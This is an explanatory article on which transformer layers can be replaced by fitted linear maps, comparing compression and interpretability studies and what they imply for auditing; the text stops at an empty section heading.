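# Which transformer layers can be replaced by simple linear models, and what that means for auditing

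## What a transformer layer computes and what it means to replace one

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers before predicting the next token. The layers share a design, but each has its own weights, learned in training. Engineers can delete some layers of a trained model, or put a single matrix in their place, and the model still predicts text almost as well. They do this to make the model cheaper to run. Auditors, who examine models for dangerous behaviour, are interested because mathematicians understand matrices much better than trained networks, so a layer that behaves like a matrix might be easier to analyse.

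### The residual stream and the block

Each layer, or block, consists of an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP part (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and the view of the transformer that centres on it goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If x is the stream as it enters a block, the block computes

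m = x + Attention(Norm(x))

new x = m + MLP(Norm(m))

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formulas for each part. For a sense of scale, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 blocks for the larger model and a stream of 2,880 numbers per token.

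Because every update is an addition, the stream after any block equals the initial vector plus all the updates so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that the stream is also the only channel through which the parts of the network pass information across layers and positions.

A function is linear, in the loose sense usual in this literature, if it has the form Wx + b, with a fixed matrix W and a fixed vector b. A transformer block departs from that form in several places. In the attention part, each head forms a weighted sum of the vectors at the current and earlier positions and multiplies it by a matrix. This would be linear if the weights were constant, but they come from a softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the scores depend on products of token vectors. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies an activation function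 to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without the activation function, the two matrices could be combined into one, as Balogh (2026) points out in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. Normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation or root mean square, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, whereas multiplying by a matrix would double it. Many recent models have a further nonlinearity, a router. In gpt-oss-120b, the MLP part consists of 128 smaller networks, and the router picks four for each token, so a small change in the input can switch the token to different weights.

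The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* gives the example of adding a vector v to the stream after block 10. Every block from 11 onwards then computes its update from a changed input, and each update changes nonlinearly. The stream after block 20 is still a sum, but its terms have changed, so it need not shift by v or by any simple function of v. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a matrix can replace a block. Whether one can depends on what training produced, so researchers have to measure it.

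Some recent models no longer fit the plain form "x plus an update". DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel residual streams per token, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four. In these designs, small matrices combine the streams into one input for each part, spread the part's output back over the streams, and mix the streams with one another. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. The main experiments on replacing layers used older single-stream models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral, and how far their results apply to multi-stream models is an open question.

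### Fitting a linear surrogate

A linear surrogate is a matrix plus a constant vector that stands in for a nonlinear part of the network. To fit one, a researcher runs a sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and records for each token the vector x that enters the part and the vector y that leaves it. Least squares then finds the W and b for which Wx + b lies closest to y, measured by the average squared distance. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, use the textbook solution to replace attention parts:

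W = Cov(y, x) · Cov(x, x)⁻¹

b = mean(y) − W · mean(x)

Here Cov(x, x) measures how the input coordinates vary together, and Cov(y, x) measures how the outputs vary with the inputs. The fit needs no gradient-based training. Balogh fits surrogates for MLPs in nearly the same way, using 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and adding a small penalty that keeps the solution stable when some input directions hardly vary. Balogh records the inputs after normalisation, so the matrix replaces only what follows the normalisation step. In GPT-2 Medium, whose stream is 1,024 numbers wide, such a surrogate has about one million parameters, compared with about 8.4 million in the MLP.

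The normalised error is the surrogate's mean squared error divided by the total variance of y. It is zero for a perfect fit and one if the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average output.

A linear surrogate for attention computes its output from the token's own vector alone. No choice of W lets it draw on the other tokens' vectors, which is the purpose of attention. Even so, *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) found that attention tolerated linear approximation better than the MLP or normalisation did.

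### Why linearity depends on the inputs

The simplest activation function, ReLU, returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. On inputs between 1 and 3, the output equals the input, so a ReLU unit is exactly linear and the normalised error is zero.

Suppose the inputs are now spread evenly between −1 and 1. The input has variance 1/3, its covariance with the output is 1/6, and the average output is 1/4, so the least-squares line is x/2 + 1/4. The output has variance 5/48 and the line's mean squared error is 1/48, which makes the normalised error 20%. Only the inputs have changed from the previous case, so how linear a layer is depends on its inputs. A surrogate that fits its calibration data well may therefore fail on text of another kind. For example, at an input of 3, this line gives 1.75, while the unit gives 3.

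The score also depends on what counts as part of the layer. If the same unit sits inside a residual connection, the output is x + ReLU(x). The best line becomes 3x/2 + 1/4 and its error is still 1/48, but the variance of the output rises to 37/48, so the normalised error falls from 20% to just under 3%. Balogh gives a version of this as one reason trained blocks look so linear. If the MLP's update is small relative to the stream, even a very nonlinear MLP yields a nearly linear block. Another reason is that GPT-2's activation function is itself close to a straight line over much of its range. Anyone comparing two published scores has to check whether they refer to the update alone or to the whole stream.

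### Deleting, replacing and describing a layer

Deleting a layer means setting its update to zero, so that the residual stream passes through unchanged. Replacing a layer with a fixed surrogate means computing its output with the same matrix and constant vector for every input. A prompt-specific surrogate describes the layer only near a single prompt. It comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, which gives the change in the output for any small change in the input.

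The ReLU unit shows how much deletion, a fixed surrogate and a local description can differ. On inputs between −1 and 1, deletion gives a mean squared error of 1/6, or 160% of the variance. This is worse than always predicting the mean output, because the mean is not zero. The fixed surrogate's error is 20% of the variance. The local description depends on where it is taken. At 0.5 it is the line y = x, which is exact for every positive input, and at −0.5 it is y = 0. Using the line from 0.5 across the whole range again gives an error of 160%, so a description that is perfect near one input can be as bad as deletion when it replaces the unit everywhere.

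A prompt-specific surrogate also doesn't save any computation, because one has to run the full model on the prompt to obtain it. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, build such surrogates by holding all tokens except the last fixed, slightly changing the last token's vector before each block, and recording how the vector after the block changes.

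Nettasinghe and Joseph's surrogate is also small in its order, which is easy to confuse with the rank of a matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A low-rank approximation keeps the strongest r of them. Its error is at most the strength of the strongest discarded direction times the length of the input, a classical bound that *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) restates with a computer-checked proof. The order of a reduced model is the number of state dimensions it carries from step to step. GPT-2 Large has a stream 1,280 numbers wide. If a rank-32 matrix computes one block's update, that update can move the stream in only 32 independent directions, but the stream remains 1,280 wide and every other block can use all of it. Nettasinghe and Joseph's model of order 32 carries only 32 numbers from each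 block to the next. An ordinary least-squares surrogate may well have full rank, and it does not lower the order.

The notion of order comes from control theory, the engineering discipline that studies how systems evolve and respond to inputs. Applying it to a transformer means treating the layer number as time and the residual stream as the state of the system. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, explains that adding an update to x has the same form as one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. Farid also notes that the analogy is weak because each block has its own weights, so the rule for updating the state changes at every step, and because there are only between 6 and about 100 steps, too few for theorems about long-run behaviour to apply directly.

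### Three senses of "faithful"

A surrogate can be faithful to the original in its output, in the model's loss, or in the response to interventions.

Normalised error measures how far the replacement's output is from the original layer's output. To measure the effect on the loss, researchers run the altered model on held-out text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A 1% rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase of about 0.01 in the average loss.

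Deleting a component and replacing it can give very different results on this measure. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied the small matrices that mix the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the model computes afresh for every token. Removing the mixing in the first half of the network raised perplexity by 41%, while fixing each matrix at its average raised it by 0.2%. These mixers are not blocks, but a block can also be indispensable without needing to adjust to each token.

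A surrogate may miss part of a layer's output and barely change the loss if later layers hardly use that part. Balogh found layers in GPT-2 Medium where sending some of the inputs through the surrogate instead of the MLP lowered perplexity slightly. Average loss can also hide failures on rare inputs. Wikipedia text contains few requests that a model should refuse, so a surrogate that destroyed the model's ability to refuse them might barely change perplexity on such text.

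A surrogate is faithful to interventions if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internal state. Nettasinghe and Joseph add a small vector associated with a concept such as toxicity to the stream before one block and measure how much the model's final score for that concept changes. They repeat this at every depth to get a gain curve, then judge their surrogate by how closely its predicted curve correlates with the measured one. A high correlation means that the surrogate captures how sensitivity varies across layers, but not necessarily that it could replace the model for predicting text.

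### Five views and two questions for auditors

Researchers have reached at least five different conclusions about which layers are replaceable and how to tell. Balogh's measurements suggest that one fixed linear map can replace the MLP in many layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph claim only that layers are close to linear around a given prompt. One view from control theory is that engineers can use its error bounds for reduced models to determine in advance how much error a smaller model will introduce. Erdogan and colleagues use a bound from statistics to choose which attention parts to replace. Basu and colleagues prove bounds only for the matrix multiplications, and for everything else they measure each layer.

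An auditor needs to know what a linear surrogate can reveal about a model, and whether the layers that are hard to compress produce safety behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. Good benchmark scores do not show that safety behaviour is intact. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) examined models that skip layers for some tokens and largely keep their ordinary task performance. On a set of harmful requests, 8.33% of the full Llama model's responses were harmful, compared with 41.67% for a layer-skipping version.

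## The view that one fixed linear map can stand in for many layers

Proponents of this view argue that a trained transformer uses much less nonlinearity than its design allows, and that on ordinary text one fixed linear map can replace an MLP, a block or even several consecutive blocks. The idea predates current language models. *Rewiring the Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTMs* (2020) proposed replacing one layer of a fully trained transformer with a linear map and using the drop in performance to measure how much the layer's nonlinearity contributes. It also suggested that residual connections might make layers less nonlinear by letting them pass their input on almost unchanged.

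### Fitting matrices between distant layers

Yom Din and colleagues tested how well a single matrix can replace several consecutive layers. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a 48-layer GPT-2 and through BERT, a 24-layer model that fills in masked words, and recorded the residual stream at one position per sentence. For every pair of layers, they fitted a matrix that predicts the later layer's vector from the earlier layer's. Their baseline copied the earlier vector unchanged, which amounts to deleting the layers in between.

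They then turned each predicted final vector into a next-token prediction and counted how often it matched the full model's top prediction. In GPT-2, the fitted matrix beat copying by more than 20 percentage points at every starting layer up to about the 44th. From early layers, it matched the full model 28% to 45% of the time. This is far too low to replace the model, but the matrix uses only a single token's vector, without the attention in the layers it skips. In BERT, the matrix recovered a fair share of the predictions even from the first ten layers, where copying failed almost completely.

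The matrices also worked on kinds of text they had not been fitted on. When the researchers fitted them on Wikipedia and applied them to news sentences, or the other way round, GPT-2's agreement scores fell by 5.5% and 8% of their original value, and BERT's scores hardly changed. Yom Din and colleagues concluded that transformers contain more linear structure than the residual connection alone can explain, but did not explain why.

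Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, looked at neighbouring layers instead. They collected the vectors entering a block as the rows of a matrix X and the vectors leaving it as the rows of Y, subtracted the averages, and scaled each matrix to a total squared length of one. Their score is

linearity = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

which is one minus the normalised error of the best linear fit. Across the models they tested, including members of the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families, the scores came out close to 1, and they put the typical value at 0.99. They also removed the most linear blocks one after another. Perplexity suffered less when they put linear maps in the gaps, and trained these maps to imitate the missing blocks, than when they left the gaps empty.

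### One matrix for a run of blocks

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, turned this into a compression method that needs no retraining. They first look for the run of blocks over which the residual stream changes direction least, measured by the cosine distance between the vectors before and after the run. Let Y be the stream just after the attention part of the last block before the run, M the output of that block's MLP, and L the stream at the end of the run. Normally Y + M enters the run and L comes out. The method removes the run and looks for a matrix T that makes

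Y + M·T ≈ L

on the calibration data. T multiplies only the MLP's output, and the MLP ends in a matrix multiplication anyway, so an engineer can multiply the two matrices together in advance and the model needs no extra parameters. Shopkhoev and colleagues fit T either by least squares or by numerically minimising the cosine distance.

In their main test, they removed eight of the 32 blocks of Llama 3 8B. They then measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of fiction passages whose last word the model has to predict, and average accuracy on a group of standard benchmarks.

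| What replaces the eight blocks | LAMBADA perplexity | Benchmark accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3.11 | 100% |
| Deletion | 2,217 | 82.5% |
| T restricted to rotations and reflections | 701 | 85.7% |
| T restricted to rescaling each coordinate | 89 | 88.4% |
| Any T, least squares | 21.2 | 89.6% |
| Any T, cosine distance | 15.9 | 90.9% |

The gap between deletion and the fitted matrix is the best evidence in the table for the linear view, because both remove the same blocks. Rescaling alone closes most of that gap, which suggests that much of the damage from deletion comes from leaving the coordinates at the wrong size for the blocks that follow. The table also shows that the benchmarks are lenient. A model with a perplexity above 2,000 kept more than four fifths of its accuracy, so a model can keep 91% of its accuracy even when its perplexity rises fivefold. Further training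 recovers much of the loss. In Llama 2 7B, the replacement raised perplexity from 3.4 to 22.4, and training only the matrix T brought it back down to 5.4.

Larger models kept more of their accuracy. At 25% compression, a 1-billion-parameter Llama kept 88%, an 8-billion one 92% and a 70-billion one 97%. Average accuracy fell as the run of replaced layers got longer, from 64.6% at 12.5% compression to 38.6% at 50%, and Shopkhoev and colleagues say that some retraining becomes necessary at high compression ratios. Accuracy also depended on the calibration text. The least-squares version kept 80% of the full model's accuracy when calibrated on plain web text and 90% when calibrated on instructions and answers. On a science quiz, calibrating on questions from the same quiz gave 89% correct answers, compared with 86% for general instruction data and 93% for the full model.

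Later methods also replace layers with a fixed linear map, but change the form of the matrix. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) inserts an unrestricted matrix where the layers were removed. The matrix is the identity plus a least-squares fit of the update those layers would have made. *PCC* (2026) fits a linear correction only for selected "pivotal" coordinates, and argues that correcting every coordinate is a mistake. It also discards corrections that make results worse on validation data.

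### Replacing the MLP and keeping attention

ReplaceMe removes everything in the run of layers, including attention. Balogh kept attention and replaced the MLP in one layer at a time with the ridge fit on 10,000 Wikipedia tokens described earlier. Balogh then measured perplexity on held-out text. The experiment covered six models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, two from the GPT-2 family and four from Pythia, a family built for research.

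| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | all 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513% |

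The strongest evidence comes from GPT-2 Large, where replacing any one of the 36 MLPs with a matrix an eighth of its size raises perplexity by less than 4%. The same holds for layers 7 to 15 of Pythia-2.8B, but replacing layers at either end raises perplexity more, and replacing the first ruins the model. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where the increase is under 4%, but the table doesn't support this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, where the smallest increases measured were 8.6% and 7.4%. Balogh tested only a few layers in each of these two models, so untested layers may have smaller increases.

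The effect of replacing the first layer's MLP in one model is a poor guide to the effect in another. The replacement makes GPT-2 Large 1.8% worse, and the four Pythia models, in order of size, 17%, 9.5%, 27% and 513% worse. Balogh suspects that the difference comes from the models' design. In GPT-2, attention runs first and the MLP works on the result, whereas in Pythia both work on the same input in parallel, which may leave more of the nonlinear computation to the MLP. The two families also differ in their training data and in how they encode word order, and Balogh did not test these explanations separately.

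Results from a third model family count against this explanation. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, made the same kind of replacement in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, a small Llama-type model that runs attention before the MLP, as GPT-2 does. If the order were decisive, llama-160m should have behaved like GPT-2. But replacing its first MLP raised perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41, compared with 2.6 points from a base of about 64 in GPT-2 Small. Whipp concludes that how linear an MLP is depends on what it learned in training, and that neither the architecture nor the activation function determines it.

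### Choosing between the matrix and the MLP token by token

A matrix that is 2% worse than the MLP on average may be slightly worse on every token or much worse on a few. Balogh measured, for each token, the loss with the matrix minus the loss with the MLP. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median difference was only 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45, which means the model gave the correct token about a third less probability with the matrix than with the MLP. Most of the increase in loss therefore comes from a small minority of tokens.

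Balogh then trained a gate to send each token either to the matrix or to the full MLP. The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the MLP's input, with one weight per coordinate and a constant, or 1,025 parameters in GPT-2 Medium. For training, Balogh labeled a position safe for the matrix if the loss difference was at or below the median. Given one safe and one unsafe position, the gate ranks them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the GPT-2 models it could still send 25% to 56% of tokens through the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1%, because a wrong decision about a typical token has almost no effect on the loss. Larger gates did no better. Balogh estimates that gates in 23 layers would save about 21% of the model's arithmetic, but did not measure whether the model ran faster.

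A lookup table would take even less compute, if certain words always needed the MLP. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need it at layer 12, because the matrix raised their average loss by more than 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. In other Wikipedia articles, 149 of these tokens appeared again. Only 47 of them still met the criterion, and for 40 the matrix now did better than the MLP. The correlation between a token's old and new scores was 0.041 on these articles and −0.062 on LAMBADA's fiction.

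Balogh takes this as proof that the need for nonlinearity depends on context and not on the word. The lists clearly fail, but this explanation is less certain. When a few occurrences of a token account for most of the added error, an average over ten occurrences is noisy, and many of the tokens with the highest averages will be there by chance. That alone would lower the correlation on new text. A comparison of gates points only weakly towards context. At layer 23, a gate that used only the contextual part of the input scored 0.605, and one that used only the token's own embedding scored 0.567. At layer 12 the scores were nearly equal, at 0.575 and 0.568.

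The ranking of layers is much more stable than the ranking of tokens. Whipp measured the linearity of each MLP on Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, and the layer-by-layer results correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between texts. Someone who finds a model's linear layers on one kind of English prose can therefore expect roughly the same ones on another. The texts did not include code, other languages or chatbot conversations.

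### Whether some MLPs do harm

Balogh goes further and claims that some of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs were "actively harmful". The claim is based on an experiment that replaced the MLPs of layers 10 to 13 with frozen matrices and then fine-tuned the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. To make the comparison fair, Balogh also gave the unmodified model the same fine-tuning.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in Wikipedia perplexity |
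|---|---|
| Four matrices, no fine-tuning | +17.9% |
| Four matrices, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning | −10.2% |
| Four matrices, further training | −13.5% |
| Original MLPs, fine-tuning only | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture of matrix and MLP | −17.3% |

Fine-tuning alone improved the model by more than either version with four matrices. If the MLPs had been harmful, the model without them should have done better than the control, but it did worse. The 10.2% improvement therefore came from training on Wikipedia, and losing the MLPs reduced it.

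The gated version beat the control by about 3%. It started from the fine-tuned model with the matrices and added 262,000 trainable gate parameters, which blend the matrix's output with the MLP's and gave the matrix an average weight of 64%. This result supports the narrower claim that a mixture of the two can be better than the MLP alone. It can't show that removing the MLPs helps, because the gated model still contains them and also has matrices and gates that the control lacks.

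The surrogates did worse on text other than Wikipedia. Inserting four matrices raised the model's LAMBADA perplexity by 36.7% before any fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning it was 38.6% above the original's. Balogh attributes this final gap to the fine-tuning, which specialised the model in Wikipedia's style, and not to the matrices, but nearly all of the gap was there before fine-tuning began. The matrices had been fitted on Wikipedia, and before fine-tuning they raised perplexity about twice as much on LAMBADA's fiction as on Wikipedia.

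Whipp ran a similar control on single layers of GPT-2 Small. Replacing the second MLP with a matrix and training it for 200 steps on Wikipedia text lowered perplexity by 6.9 points relative to the untouched model, but training the original MLP for the same 200 steps lowered it by 20.7 points. At the eleventh MLP, perplexity was 2 points higher than the untouched model's with the trained matrix and 20.4 points lower with the trained original. None of the smaller replacements Whipp tried matched the trained original.

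Balogh's follow-up study of GPT-2 Small, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), gives a further reason for doubt. Balogh sorted tokens by how many of seven particular neurons in the last MLP were active, then deleted that MLP's output. Perplexity rose by 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven was active and by 10.1% where all seven were. Balogh describes the MLP's contribution to the second group as mildly counterproductive noise, but removing it made predictions worse there too. The pattern did not reappear in GPT-2 Medium or Large.

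### How the residual stream inflates linearity scores

Razzhigaev and colleagues raise the main objection to the linear view themselves. The score of 0.99 covers the whole residual stream, so a block that makes only a small update can look linear whatever it computes, as with the ReLU unit inside a residual connection.

Suppose that the stream entering a block has length 10, and that the block adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it, which no linear map can predict at all. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the output is 100 + 1 = 101. Copying the input leaves an error of squared length 1, so the copy explains 100/101 of that squared length, or 99.0%. If the vectors average to zero, this is also the linearity score. The block scores 0.99 although its own computation is entirely nonlinear, and it would score zero if the update were scored alone.

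The calculation extends to updates that are partly predictable. Let ρ be the squared length of the update divided by that of the input, and R the share of the update that a matrix can predict. With the update still at right angles to the input, the score for the whole stream is

(1 + ρR) / (1 + ρ)

In the example ρ is 0.01, so the score can only range from 0.990 when R is zero to 1 when R is one. A block whose update is half linear would score 0.995. If ρ were 0.1, a score of 0.99 would mean that the matrix predicts 89% of the update. A published score of 0.99 could therefore come from a block whose update has no linear structure or from one whose update is mostly linear, and a reader can't tell which without knowing the relative size of the update.

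Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the updates are small compared with the stream, and that linearity drops considerably when they subtract the input and score the update alone. They also found that a few tokens in some layers of OPT-1.3B had far larger errors than the rest, which fits Balogh's skewed losses. In another experiment, they trained small models with a penalty that pulled the stream's vectors in successive layers closer together. The updates of these models became less linear, and a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The similarity between a block's input and output therefore seems to be a poor guide to how linear the block's computation is.

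The objection doesn't apply to results that measure loss, such as Balogh's perplexity figures, because the later layers and the final prediction respond to the update however small it is. It also doesn't apply to comparisons that use copying the input as the baseline. Yom Din and colleagues beat that baseline by a wide margin, and in ReplaceMe it corresponds to deletion, which gives a perplexity of 2,217. Balogh's per-layer figures, however, compare the matrix only with the full MLP, not with deletion. In layer 5 of GPT-2 Large, replacing the MLP with the matrix raises perplexity by only 0.4%. If deleting the MLP did the same, the small increase would show that the layer is unimportant on this text, but not whether it is linear.

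The objection also doesn't apply to results that fit only the update, such as Whipp's scores, which compare the MLP's own output with the best linear prediction of it. In GPT-2 Small, the predictable share rises from 0.79 in the first MLP to 0.996 in the third, falls to 0.22 in the ninth and is 0.71 in the last. Pythia-160M has the same width, depth and activation function, but it scores 0.45 at its second MLP, where GPT-2 Small scores 0.95, and 0.99 at its last. The linear view is therefore right about some MLPs even by this stricter measure, but the general claim that "transformers are nearly linear" is wrong.

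Scores for the update can also mislead, because they give the most weight to the coordinates that vary most. In GPT-2 Small, one output coordinate can have about a hundred times the typical variance. The third MLP's score of 0.996 comes largely from a single direction, and the matrix explains only 16% of the variance in the median coordinate. The first MLP of Pythia-160M has a lower overall score, 0.92, but its median coordinate scores 0.89, so the linearity there is spread across the whole output.

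A good fit doesn't guarantee a low cost in perplexity either, as Whipp's replacements show.

| MLP replaced | Share of update explained | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 2nd | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11th | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 2nd | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m, 1st | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, 4th | 0.98 | 40 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two layers | 0.04 to 0.07 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

In llama-160m, substituting a matrix that captures 96% of the update nearly triples perplexity. Whipp's explanation is that the stream is sensitive to small errors early on, and every later layer receives those errors. In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the matrix captures almost none of the update, but perplexity rises by only 15% to 26%, presumably because the model can largely do without these updates.

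Adding a few polynomial terms to the matrix does little to capture what these MLPs do beyond the linear part. Whipp added products of pairs of input features to the surrogate, which explained less than one further percentage point of the variance in the median MLP. In the follow-up on GPT-2 Small, Balogh fitted polynomials of up to the seventh degree to the matrix's error in layer 9, on the tokens where that error was largest, and they explained at most 6% of it.

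### Replacing several layers at once

Most of the small perplexity increases reported so far come from replacing one layer while the rest of the model stays intact. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted matrices to the updates of whole blocks, including attention, and then replaced several blocks in sequence. In Mistral 7B, the share of the update that a matrix could predict rose with depth, from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 in the middle and 0.93 in the last. Replacing only the last block raised perplexity by 1.7 points, from a base of about 11. Skipping just that block's MLP raised it by 3.05 points, so the matrix preserved some of the block's useful computation. Replacing five blocks raised perplexity by 151 points.

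As the number of replaced blocks grew to five, the share that the matrices explained fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Salfati gives two reasons. Each matrix leaves an error in the residual stream, and the errors add up. The altered stream also changes the inputs to later blocks, so a matrix fitted on the original model's activations receives inputs it was not fitted for.

Balogh ran into the same problem when replacing only MLPs. Replacing twelve of GPT-2 Medium's middle MLPs with matrices all at once raised perplexity by 246%. When Balogh instead replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the other layers for 50 steps after each replacement, perplexity matched the original model's with five MLPs replaced and ended 72% above it with all twelve replaced. The "five layers at zero cost" in Balogh's summary therefore include the benefit of fine-tuning, which alone lowered perplexity by 14.8% in the larger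 experiment.

ReplaceMe removes eight blocks and leaves a usable model, which seems to contradict Salfati. One difference is that a single matrix for the whole run introduces one error, while eight in a row would introduce eight. But Shopkhoev and colleagues also tried eight separate matrices, one for each removed block. Compared with a single matrix, this worsened LAMBADA perplexity from 21 to 38 in Llama 3 8B but improved it from 9.9 to 6.0 in a Mistral 7B model. Several surrogates can evidently work together in a model of the type that stopped working when Salfati used five.

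The amount of calibration data may explain part of the discrepancy. Salfati used 8,192 tokens to estimate up to 4,096 coefficients for each output coordinate of the matrix in Mistral, or as few as two tokens per coefficient. With so little data, ordinary least squares can explain about half the variance of pure noise on the tokens it was fitted to. Salfati's penalty on large coefficients reduces this effect, but the scores were still computed on the calibration tokens. The values of 0.45 to 0.64 for the blocks between the first and the last therefore probably overstate how linear those blocks are. Shopkhoev and colleagues used about 8,000 text samples and recommend roughly as many tokens as the matrix has entries, which is almost 17 million for a stream 4,096 wide. They found that benchmark accuracy was stable by 1,000 samples, while perplexity kept improving with more. The two experiments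 also chose their blocks differently and measured perplexity on different text, so comparing them doesn't show how much of Salfati's failure came from the number of replaced blocks and how much from poorly estimated matrices.

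## The view that layers are linear only around a given prompt

Nettasinghe and Joseph claim only that a linear model computed around one prompt predicts how the network responds to a small perturbation there. This claim is more modest than that of the researchers who fit fixed surrogates.

That a layer is linear in this local sense is no discovery, because any smooth function looks straight under enough magnification. If f is a layer and J is its Jacobian at x, then for a small change d

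f(x + d) = f(x) + J·d + remainder

The length of the remainder is at most K/2 times the squared length of d, where K measures how quickly the Jacobian changes near x. Halving d therefore cuts the remainder to about a quarter. This holds for attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GPT-2's, in both trained and untrained models. It fails at kinks, such as ReLU's at zero, and at the jumps that occur when a router switches a token to other weights.

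Nettasinghe and Joseph make the stronger claim that, for trained transformers, a local model of low order (32 in their main tests) is enough. They had some reason to expect regularity, because *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) had studied 38 open models and found that the strongest directions of their Jacobians become aligned during training.

### Reducing a prompt to 32 numbers per layer

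The surrogate tracks only the last token's vector and keeps all others fixed. Keeping them fixed introduces no error when only the last token's vector is changed, because earlier tokens in GPT-2 never receive information from later ones. But the surrogate can't describe the effect of changing an earlier token's vector.

Each experiment concerns one concept, such as toxicity. The researchers take labelled comments and average the last-token vectors entering each block, separately for toxic and non-toxic comments. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the concept direction at that depth. The model's final concept score is the component of its final vector along the last of these directions.

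They then choose 32 directions at each depth, starting with the concept direction itself. To find the other 31, they average the blocks' Jacobians over a set of prompts, trace how a push along the concept direction spreads through these averages, and collect the new directions it reaches. Control engineers call this a Krylov construction. Directions chosen this way predicted the model's responses better than 31 random directions did, especially on the harder tasks.

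If the columns of P are the 32 directions before a block, those of P′ the 32 directions after it, and A the block's Jacobian at the prompt, the surrogate for the block is

P′ᵀ · A · P

This 32-by-32 matrix expands the 32 numbers into a full vector, applies the Jacobian, and keeps only the part of the result along the next 32 directions.

A small example shows why the concept direction alone is not enough. Suppose one block turns a push of 1 along the concept direction into 0.6 along it and 0.8 along a second direction. The next block adds half of the second component to the first, so the final push along the concept direction is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. A surrogate of order one that kept only the concept direction would lose the 0.8 after the first block and predict 0.6.

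### The gain curve

The gain at a block is the change in the final concept score per unit of push before that block. In the surrogate, we get it by multiplying the concept direction by the matrices of that block and each later block in turn, then measuring the result along the final concept direction.

With a state of only one number, the matrices are ordinary factors. Suppose that three blocks multiply a perturbation by 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5.

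| Push added before | Factors it passes through | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1.2 × 0.9 × 1.5 | 1.62 |
| Block 2 | 0.9 × 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Block 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

These three gains form the gain curve. The second block is the worst place to push, because the perturbation shrinks there without first growing in block 1. To measure the same curve in the full model, Nettasinghe and Joseph add 0.1 times the concept direction before a block in one run and subtract it in another, then divide the difference between the two final scores by 0.2.

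The gains also determine how to spread a push over several layers so that the sum of the squared pushes is as small as possible. The best pushes are proportional to the gains. In the example, raising the score by 1 with a single push before block 3 requires a sum of 0.444, while the best combination requires 0.149. Three equal pushes require 0.150, because the three gains are so similar. The gains in GPT-2 Large evidently differ more. There, equal pushes at all layers generally required a sum two to five times as large as the combination derived from the surrogate did, and a push before the last block alone often required one ten times as large. Nettasinghe and Joseph measured these sums in the full model, so the surrogate's predictions were accurate enough to use for choosing the pushes.

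### Results in the GPT-2 family

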